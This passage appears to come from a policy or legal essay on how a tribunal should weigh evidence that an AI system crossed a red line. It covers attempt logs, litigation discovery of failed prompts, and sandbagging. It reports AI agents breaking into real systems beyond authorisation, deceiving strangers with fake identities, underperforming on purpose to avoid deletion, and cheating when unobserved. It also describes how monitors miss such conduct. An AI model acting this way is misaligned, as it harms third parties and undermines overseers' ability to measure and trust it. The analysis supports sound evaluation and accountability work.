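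Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that account. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not much change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards carrying on. It also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they said they believed.

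A third model, an internal research prototype, had seemed to behave best, because it stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When the researchers replayed that run, the model carried on attacking most of the time. Anyone citing the original transcript as proof that the model behaves well would have been relying on luck, as an accuser can be when citing a single bad transcript.

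Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism of this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They criticised researchers for relying on anecdotes, reading human traits into behaviour and lacking a clear theory to test.

A defender of incident reports can reply that one well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, as Brox accepted about Getty's experiments. AISI claims little more for its runs, calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and saying it cannot yet tell how likely it is elsewhere. Researchers can also go beyond anecdote by adding comparisons, as Anthropic did with its replays. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, where that model took a severely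 harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is most useful against an accuser's claims about motive. A log can show that an agent created fake identities and sent messages from them. But AISI itself is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so proving that it *intended* to deceive them would need much more evidence.

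### Where the defence works

The defence is strongest against a conduct claim about ordinary use. Inspectors who used prompts that no customer would write could repair their case by finding out what customers type and testing with that. The developer should not expect a tribunal to reject a whole test campaign because most of it was contrived. Smith rejected most of Getty's prompts, but the few realistic ones still helped Getty win on the older versions, under a rule that required only one case.

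Strange prompts or disabled filters are usually a weak defence against a capability claim, because neither means that the model lacks the ability. The developer has a better argument if the target was unrealistic. A simulated network may have weaker defences than a real one, and success against it may then reveal little about real attacks. The incidents at Anthropic partly overcome this objection because the systems were real. However, Anthropic says its models got in by basic methods and did not need any complex vulnerability, so the incidents are evidence only of an ability to break into poorly protected systems.

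A test with the safeguards off cannot support a claim about the safeguards, but a later check can show whether they would have worked. Anthropic checked its three main incidents and found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and that the filters for autonomous work in its coding product would have blocked two. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. These are the developer's own results, so a tribunal would want an independent tester to repeat them.

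The defence fails when harm has already happened. A company whose data a model has taken is harmed whether or not the model was being tested. The break-ins that Anthropic reported would breach the World Economic Forum's proposed rule against unauthorised access, unlike the invented inspectors' attack on their own network. The test conditions then matter mainly for deciding who was responsible, which could be the developer that trained the model, the partner that built the test or whoever left the connection open. AISI's case is less clear, because its agents' most serious attempts failed. A rule that requires serious damage would not cover them, but a rule against attempts might.

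### Did the tester ask for the forbidden act?

If the tester told the system to do the forbidden thing, the test may prove little about the system's own tendencies, even if it resembles real use in every other way. Getty accepted a limit of this sort when it agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its trade marks. If somebody asks for a picture with "Getty Images" written on it, the model is following an instruction. One image that did support a finding came from a user who asked for a Japanese temple garden and got a watermark as well.

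The inspectors in the invented case asked for the attack, so their successes are no evidence that the model would attack anybody uninvited. This doesn't matter if the red line forbids the ability to attack or compliance with such a request. If it forbids systems from launching attacks on their own initiative, the inspectors have tested the wrong behaviour.

The tests at Anthropic are harder to classify. The testers asked for a break-in at a fictional company but set no limits on where the models could look, and the models chose the real victims themselves. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Replays of one incident suggest that the instructions were partly to blame. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that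 nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

AISI told its agents to solve the challenge and gave them no instructions about whether they could deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a fitting name for an agent that achieves its goal by means that the person who set the goal would never have approved.

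A tribunal could judge how much of the goal came from the tester by asking what else the agent could have done. If the forbidden act was the only way to finish the task, the tester came close to ordering it, even without meaning to. It looked that way to the agent in AISI's misconfigured runs. But customers also set tasks that turn out to be impossible, and most would expect an agent to report failure rather than deceive a stranger. Runs in which the agent had a permitted route and the instructions to follow it are the hardest for a developer to explain away, so a tribunal would want to know how many of the ten runs were like this.

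## Must the failed attempts be disclosed?

AISI can count those runs because it kept its own records. A company accused based on someone else's tests usually can't do the same unless the accuser hands over the log of attempts, including the failures. Since 2024, US judges have ruled on several requests for such records in copyright suits over text that one side prompted a chatbot to produce. These suits are only analogies for a red-line dispute, and the rulings depend partly on an American rule that protects lawyers' preparations for trial.

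### The New York Times and Tremblay

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of a model reproducing long passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these examples, a figure that remains unproven. The newspaper's lawyers replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

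Another suit against OpenAI, Tremblay v. OpenAI, produced two opposite rulings on failed attempts. Lawyers for the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors had used ChatGPT to generate summaries of their clients' books and attached them to the complaint. The authors claimed that the summaries were accurate because OpenAI had trained the model on the books. OpenAI asked for the account details and all prompts and outputs from the lawyers' tests. The authors agreed to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the attached summaries but not the rest, which the court called "negative test results".

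The authors relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party prepares for litigation. As the lawyers Zolner and Farrior explain, American courts distinguish between two kinds. The opposing party can obtain "fact" work product if it has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. "Opinion" work product, which reveals a lawyer's impressions and theories, is much harder to obtain.

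In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered disclosure. He regarded the settings and negative results as closer to fact, and held that the authors had in any case given up protection by relying on the positive results. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests, but Illman was not persuaded, because nobody could replicate the lawyers' tests without their exact prompts and settings.

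In August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled him. She reasoned that the prompts revealed how the lawyers who wrote them thought ChatGPT should be questioned. That made the material opinion work product, and OpenAI had not met the higher standard for obtaining it. In October a court in New York also refused a request to compel disclosure in the New York Times case, though it left open the possibility of another request.

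Illman's point about replication seems right as a matter of science, but Martínez-Olguín was answering a legal question. She found that the law protected the failures, not that they were irrelevant to the strength of the evidence.

### The Concord orders

In Concord v. Anthropic, the lyrics case, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen addressed this question several times, and her answer changed as the publishers' plans for the evidence became clearer.

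Anthropic first asked for every prompt that the publishers' side had entered into Claude, with its settings, date and time. The publishers had already produced 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs, which they said were all they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest to answer the allegation that infringing lyrics were easy to obtain. It told the court that this argument "fails if those successes required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

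In May 2025, Judge Van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make the publishers disclose their failed prompts to Anthropic. She agreed with the Tremblay ruling that failed prompts were work product. She also accepted that a party can't use the protection as "both a shield and a sword", which here would mean relying on the favourable results of an investigation while hiding the rest. But she held that any disclosure should go no further than fairness required. The publishers had so far cited their prompts only as examples, so it was too early to know what Anthropic would need in reply. She left Anthropic free to ask again.

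In January Anthropic agreed to maintain Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. By October the publishers planned to argue that these guardrails were ineffective, citing, among other evidence, that their investigators had got past them. Van Keulen held that Anthropic must then be able to obtain in discovery "the number of times its guardrails did not fail", as quoted in a joint filing by Concord Music Group and Anthropic.

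The judge ordered the publishers to disclose numbers but not the prompts themselves. For the random sample of 5 million records, they had to state how many prompts were their own, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. She did not make them reveal their investigators' usernames. Anthropic holds the records of what each account typed, so the usernames would have given it "the key it needs to unlock the door" to the prompts.

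The publishers resisted giving the same three numbers for about 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by searching for their songs. They said the set was so small that Anthropic might work out which prompts were theirs. In November, Van Keulen ordered them to provide the numbers but barred Anthropic from asking about them in depositions, the sworn interviews before trial, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*.

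Anthropic still wanted the prompts, saying it was "entitled to the full picture" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs*, 2025). Atkins (2025) reported in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* that the publishers, at a hearing on 16 December, called the request an overbroad third attempt to get around their protection.

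Two days later Van Keulen granted part of the request. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* reports that she treated investigations before the suit differently from those after it. The publishers planned to call investigators and employees to testify that they had obtained infringing lyrics despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do". To test that testimony, Anthropic would need to compare the successful prompts with the unsuccessful ones, check whether anybody had used jailbreaks, and ask whether ordinary users would write such prompts. It could not do this from numbers alone. Van Keulen therefore ordered the publishers to produce every prompt these witnesses had submitted after the suit began, successful or not, along with the outputs.

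According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision*, the order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to a witness to use, but not the lawyers' other prompts. If the order had also excluded the prompts given to a witness, the publishers could have protected any prompt by having a lawyer write it first.

The publishers said they would use the pre-suit investigation mainly to show that Claude was easy to use in this way and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. Van Keulen thought the wording of the failed prompts mattered less for that purpose, and she let the publishers keep those prompts secret because Anthropic would have the ratio of successes to failures. This is a reasonable compromise. The ratio is an imperfect measure of ease, since Claude is not easy to use in this way if an expert needs a week to write each prompt, even if half the prompts work. But Anthropic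 already had the successful prompts that the publishers relied on, so it could see how elaborate those were.

Van Keulen explained the fairness principle by saying that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The numerator is the number of successes, and the denominator is the total number of attempts. Without that total, the court can't judge what a witness's successes show about the guardrails. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* Cox and Dabdoub (2026) read the order as a warning that selective disclosure distorts cross-examination.

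In each order, the amount of disclosure depended on what the accuser wanted to prove. An accuser who offered examples of infringement had to disclose only the records behind them. One who claimed that guardrails were failing also had to disclose numbers, and one who made a claim about what anyone could do had to disclose the prompts. A red-line tribunal could follow this approach without adopting the work-product doctrine. Public inspectors whose job is to test AI systems have a weaker case for secrecy than a private party's lawyers, and a treaty or statute could require them from the start to keep and disclose a log.

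In April 2026 the district judge, Eumi Lee, paused most of the proceedings for about 90 days and put off a motion for relief from Van Keulen's orders, without specifying which ones (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions*, 2026). On 21 October she heard argument on whether training Claude on lyrics was lawful but did not rule (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*). At another hearing nine days later, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Atkins, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, 2026). In November she dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026). Those claims appear to belong to a separate, later suit. As of late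 November, public reporting shows no final decision in the original case.

### What an attempt log must hold

The total number of attempts is only one of the things an accused developer needs in order to check a result. In the invented case, a usable log would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What the developer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of each attempt | Whether the inspectors tested the model named in the accusation |
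| System prompt (standing instructions to the model), randomness setting, and which filters were on | Whether the conditions match the claim, and whether anyone can repeat the test |
| Tools, scaffold and limits on time or computing | How much help the model had, and whether it ran out of time |
| Every attempt in full, including abandoned ones | How the successes compare with the failures |
| Links between attempts | Whether the inspectors reused what they had learned, so that the attempts were not independent |
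| The grader, its instructions and each of its decisions | Whether the grader made mistakes, or the inspectors changed the standard partway through |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Whether the inspectors dropped inconvenient results |
| Stopping rule, with the date they wrote it | Whether they stopped because they had a result they liked |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make a similar case for ordinary performance tests. They divide a log into what the agent received, what it did step by step, what it submitted, and how the grader judged the submission. A pass-or-fail score discards nearly all of this. They collect examples from earlier research in which reading the logs changed what a score meant. Some agents had found the answers online, and others had altered the code that graded them. Other problems lowered scores.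 A scoring bug had reduced one model's result by 16%, and errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests.

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The researchers took the logs of 13 models on its 50 tasks, asked two language models whether the grader should have accepted each answer, and then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had a database or grading error.

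The score was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five tries. It averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The agents therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so they were marked as failing half the original test almost regardless of ability.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when customers pressed for an exception to the rules. Both models are old, but their age doesn't affect the point that models with similar scores can behave differently.

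This is good evidence that reading logs can overturn a result, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers chose one test and began with tasks that almost every agent failed. This made them more likely to find errors that make scores too low. Some of the researchers also work for organisations that make log-analysis tools. But another team had already independently found many of the same faults in τ-Bench.

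Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that reading logs replaces one problem with another, since nobody can read millions of words by hand and a language model may misread them. They reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing a long task, and recommend checking the language model's labels against human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions. For an accusation as serious as crossing a red line, a person should read at least every transcript that either side relies on.

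### Three levels of disclosure

The simplest form of disclosure is for the inspectors to report two counts, such as 10,000 attempts and three that the grader marked as successes. This prevents them from passing off a long search as a short one, and it reveals almost nothing dangerous. But the developer can't tell from these counts whether the prompts were realistic, whether the grader was right, or what the inspectors counted as an attempt.

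Categorised results are more informative. In December Van Keulen ordered the publishers to break their figures down into positive results, disputed results (including lyrics that Claude had allegedly made up), cases where the guardrails worked, and other outputs that did not infringe. She acknowledged that the sorting would be partly subjective but did not think a disagreement over labels justified withholding the figures.

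Suppose that the inspectors in the invented case sort their attempts like this:

- 3 successes, according to the grader
- 6,200 refusals by the model
- 1,800 crashes of the simulated network
- 1,997 attempts in which the model tried the attack and failed

The rate is now open to argument. For a claim about safeguards, the refusals count in the developer's favour but the crashes are uninformative, so the relevant rate is 3 in 8,200. For a claim about what the model can do when it tries, the refusals are excluded too, and the rate rises to 3 in 2,000, five times the original figure. An accuser may therefore have its own good reasons to disclose the failures.

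Categories are weak because the party with the log decides which attempts go into each. If the inspectors move an inconvenient group of attempts from "failed" to "crashed", the developer cannot tell.

The most thorough option is to give the full log under seal to a neutral expert, whom the tribunal appoints and both sides can question. The expert can confirm the three successes, read a random sample of the failures and check whether the runs logged as crashes did crash. The tribunal would receive a report on those points instead of 10,000 transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for performance tests, with redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. They add that several well-known coding leaderboards already publish their logs.

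Expert review is slower and more expensive, and the developer has to trust somebody else's reading of the evidence against it. A tribunal can reduce the need for that trust by also showing the log to the developer's outside lawyers and specialists, who would be barred from passing it to the company's engineers. Courts already use such restrictions. In the Concord case, Van Keulen let Anthropic restrict access to its training datasets and detailed usage figures to the other side's lawyers, but she refused to let it restrict all its records of prompts and outputs in the same way.

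The number of attempts is enough to expose exaggeration. Sorting the attempts into categories will often settle a dispute about rates, if both sides accept the sorting. If the accusation is about how the inspectors got the result, or whether the grader was right, someone independent needs to see the transcripts.

### What a log could give away

If the red line concerns nerve agents, the three successes may be working recipes. The failures can be dangerous too, because a recipe that almost works may need only one correction, and a list of prompts that got past a filter would help others get past it. These risks are a strong reason not to publish the log, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a cleared expert, who can report that a recipe would work without repeating it.

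An expert who wants a language model's help with 10,000 transcripts would also need to run it in a secure setting. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) describes a US decision that barred the parties from putting any of each other's material into consumer AI products, partly because nobody could reliably retrieve or delete it afterwards.

The inspectors may not want the log to reveal methods they will use on the next company, and its transcripts may contain the developer's private instructions to its model. Sealing the log protects both interests reasonably well, and neither seems important enough to justify finding a breach on evidence that nobody outside the inspectorate has examined.

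The inspectors' more practical worry is that if they disclose their three prompts, the developer could block those and announce that it had fixed the problem, although a slightly reworded version would still work. If the tribunal then repeated the test on the live product, the accusation would appear to be false. But the developer needs details to make a proper repair, and users remain exposed until it does.

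Doing things in the right order can solve most of this. The developer first gives the tribunal or its expert access to a preserved copy of the accused version, and the expert does the confirmation run on it. The inspectors then disclose two of the three prompts and leave the third with the expert. If the developer's repair stops the first two but not the third, it has probably blocked particular wordings without fixing the weakness. One held-back prompt is only a rough check, so the expert should also try new variations.

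The preserved copy also matters for the accused developer, which can't show that the inspectors' result was a fluke if the version they tested no longer exists.

### Failures that nobody records

A duty to disclose recorded failures gives testers a reason not to record them. An inspector could experiment for a month without keeping notes, find a prompt that works, and then start a log in which it succeeds on the first attempt. Parties can easily adapt to such rules. Zolner and Farrior, for example, suggest that lawyers who want to protect their prompts from disclosure should put more of their own impressions and opinions into them.

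The obvious remedy is test software that automatically records every attempt from the first day, including exploratory ones, with no way for testers to turn the recording off. At the end of each day, the inspectors could also lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with the tribunal. This is a short code calculated from the log file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The fingerprint would expose later deletions, but not attempts that the inspectors made on another machine.

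The developer's records can help identify failed attempts that the inspectors didn't disclose. If the inspectors used the public product, the developer has a record of what their accounts sent, as Anthropic did for the publishers' accounts. A neutral expert could compare that record with the inspectors' own without telling the developer which accounts belonged to the inspectors. This doesn't work if the inspectors ran a model with published weights on their own computers.

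### Inferring something from a missing log

A party may say that it has no log. Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic evidence, describes a US court that took a "trust-but-verify" approach to this answer. The party must swear to it, and the court may penalize the party if the records later turn up in a cloud account.

A missing log is more suspicious when innocent explanations are rare. Suppose that 50% of testers whose failures would damage their case produce no log, compared with 5% of other testers. A missing log then multiplies the odds that the failures were damaging by ten. If hardly anyone keeps logs, and the figures are 95% and 90%, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. A general duty to record attempts would therefore make missing logs both less common and more informative.

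Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the loss was careless but harms the other side, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. This rule seems a sensible starting point for a red-line tribunal, which could also refuse to hear an argument that depends on the missing records. Anthropic reserved the right to ask for that remedy if the publishers withheld their numbers for the 15,000 records.

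If the inspectors deliberately concealed failed attempts, the tribunal could assume that those attempts were numerous or embarrassing and then consider the remaining evidence, but the concealment would not show that the model is safe. If server logs independently prove that the model carried out the prohibited attack, the claim that it is capable of the attack can still stand, although the tribunal would want to be sure that the inspectors had not faked the logs too. A claim about how often the attack succeeds would fail unless the tribunal could establish the number of attempts in some other way.

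It can sometimes do this roughly. If the inspectors had access for 14 days, ran at most 50 copies of the simulated network at once, and needed at least an hour for each attempt, they made no more than 14 × 24 × 50 = 16,800 attempts. Three genuine successes would then mean that at least about 0.018% of their attempts succeeded.

The same reasoning applies to a developer without a log. A company that cites 10,000 clean runs but can't produce the transcripts may have excluded the bad runs, or its agent may have crashed before it could do anything prohibited. A tribunal should give those runs little weight, but it can't treat the missing transcripts as proof that the model crossed the line.

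## What changes if the system may be hiding its ability?

A developer's perfect log of 10,000 failed attempts will still mislead a tribunal if the model could have succeeded but held back. The accuser will probably blame sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But low scores have other causes, including some that are the accuser's fault.

### Who lowered the score?

A model may sandbag on its own. If it has picked up the idea that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to retraining or a cancelled release, it may give wrong answers to avoid those outcomes. A developer may also instruct or train the model to do badly on the relevant tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows for both possibilities.

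Often there is no hiding at all and the testing is simply weak, as it was before the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes some accidents that are harder to classify. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, so that the model fails the test even though it still has the ability. Or a developer may train a model to stop refusing, and the model then accepts every task but does some of them badly. The developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone in either case.

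The low score is misleading about the model's ability whether the developer arranged the failures or the model sandbagged on its own. The cause matters a great deal for blame, however, because in the first case the developer tampered with the evidence, and in the second it was misled along with everyone else.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose a tribunal starts with a 50% chance that a model has the forbidden ability. Out of 200 such models, 100 would be capable and 100 would not. The incapable models all fail the test. If capable models fail 10% of the time, 10 of them fail too, so 10 of the 110 failures come from capable models, and a failed test leaves a 9% chance that the model is capable. If capable models fail 70% of the time because some may be hiding their ability, 70 of the 170 failures come from capable models, and the chance is 41%.

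A failure rate of 70% implies a strong suspicion of hiding. If a capable model that hides always fails, and one that tries still fails 10% of the time, the figures are as follows:

| Chance that a capable model would hide | Chance that a capable model fails | Chance of capability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 16% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Two in three | 70% | 41% |
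| Certain | 100% | 50% |

More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem. If the model were not hiding its ability, a second independent failure would reduce the chance that it is capable from 9% to 1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability on every test, two failures leave a 9.8% chance that the model is capable, and 10,000 failures still leave about 9%. The developer needs a different kind of test, one that is harder for a model to fail on purpose.

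A verified success keeps its force, because a model can fail on purpose but can't complete an attack that is beyond its ability.

### Do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. A model needs some of this awareness to sandbag selectively, but having it does not mean that the model will sandbag. A student, for example, usually tries harder when he knows that he is sitting an exam.

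Recent models recognise many tests but rarely say so. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it recognised. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

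There is less evidence of actual sandbagging, and it comes mainly from experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release. In one experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers but submitted failing ones, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Such experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do it when testers haven't supplied a motive.

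In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems in actual use did not consistently show the abilities needed to undermine human control, and that systems that showed them in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported no evidence that models then in use could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways. Both assessments predate the models a tribunal would now have to judge.

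Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a more recent check. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts of a version without safeguards taking chemical and biological tests, and 300 of Mythos 5.1 taking hacking tests. A grader model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader would have caught every case, finding none in 500 means, with 95% confidence, that the model sandbagged in less than about 0.6% of transcripts on the chemical and biological tests.

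That condition is doubtful, because the grader saw only what the model wrote. Anthropic calls the check "lightweight", and elsewhere in the card it describes awareness of being tested that did not appear in the text. An early version of the model handled a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user well. But when researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, the output suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

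### Models that behave worse in tests

OpenAI found that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although one would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether the models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

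The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the warnings for part of the attack. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

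*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models that found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. The models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested only one such line on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

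A tribunal therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness, because it doesn't know in which direction to adjust the test results. Developers could help by measuring the effect for each model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has not done this for Mythos 5.2. The company reported strong signs of awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Until developers provide measurements of the effect, both an accuser who makes a conduct claim and a developer who denies one need records of real use even more than usual.

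### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting them with software that detected an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

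The case against Volkswagen began when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions-measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than the standard allowed, while a car from another maker generally stayed within it. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator then tested the recalled cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

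Regulators responded by making their tests harder to anticipate. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, but did not say what they would be. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, which new types of car had to pass from September 2017. Portable equipment measured their exhaust in real traffic.

Testers of AI systems can copy some of this by varying their tests without notice and building them from real work. But OpenAI warns that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Some dangerous abilities also can't be measured in ordinary use, as a diesel car's emissions can, because a model may go for years without a genuine request for help with a nerve agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that people probably don't yet use AI for many of the tasks that worry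 evaluators, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic it looks.

The Volkswagen precedent also covers only hiding that a developer arranged. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who ordered it. A model that began to sandbag by itself might leave no such code or orders in the company's files.

### When every failure counts as hiding

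Some accusers may go further and treat a success as proof of the ability and a failure as proof that the model is hiding it. No developer could clear itself against such an accuser, so running the test would be pointless.

Suspicion of hiding can make a clean result uninformative, but it can't turn the result into evidence of guilt. In the table of failed tests, even a model that would certainly hide ends up at 50%, where it started. To use the failures as evidence of guilt, the accuser has to find something about them that is more common in models that hide than in models that really lack the ability.

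Taylor and colleagues tested whether experts could find such signs. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on tests. The other three were honest, but the team could give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

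Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team was trying to fool the second. Both sandbaggers also came from the same open model, Llama 3.3. Real sandbaggers might be easier to catch if they reasoned about sandbagging in readable text, or harder if they adapted to the investigation. Still, in the first round the second team accused every honest model and only one of the two sandbaggers, so a tribunal should be very wary of an expert who says that a transcript "looks like" sandbagging.

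Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After Taylor and colleagues trained the models on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbaggers showed their full ability, but some honest models improved as well. In other experiments with models trained to hide abilities, fine-tuning was also the most reliable way to recover those abilities. A higher score after training is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence that it was hiding anything before. One example can't teach a model much, but an accuser who used thousands of worked solutions would have to show that the training hadn't taught the model the forbidden ability.

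*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test to detect sandbagging from scores alone, without access to the system. The test comes from a simplified mathematical model of a system that might face decommissioning if it seemed too dangerous, so it would need validation on real AI systems before a tribunal could rely on it.

### Grounds for a wider search

A wider search mostly costs time and money, while a false finding of concealment brands an honest company as a cheat. The inspectors should therefore need much less evidence to continue testing than to accuse anyone of hiding. Any of the following signs would be a reasonable ground for more tests, but each has innocent explanations that the inspectors should check:

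| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model does much worse on forbidden tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills | It is refusing, or the forbidden tasks are harder | Give both sets of tasks to a model known to be honest |
| Its score drops when testers say that high scores bring restrictions | Chance, or confusing instructions | Repeat on fresh tasks, after deciding how large a drop counts |
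| Its written reasoning discusses failing on purpose | It considered the idea and rejected it | See whether its answers actually got worse |
| Its score jumps after very little training | It had misunderstood the required format | Give an honest model the same training |

Evaluation awareness should not be on this list. If models identify most tests, awareness by itself would justify an endless investigation of every developer.

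The inspectors should also decide in advance what the wider search will include and when it will stop. It should normally include fine-tuning, and they should first try the method on reference models that have the ability and hide it. If the method recovers the ability from those models but finds nothing in the accused one, the developer has real evidence that its model isn't hiding the ability. Suppose the search lowers the chance that a capable model hides its ability undetected from two in three to 5%. A capable model would then fail the test 14.5% of the time, and the chance that a model is capable despite failing would drop from 41% to 13%. No honest test could reduce that chance to zero.

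### Grounds for an adverse inference

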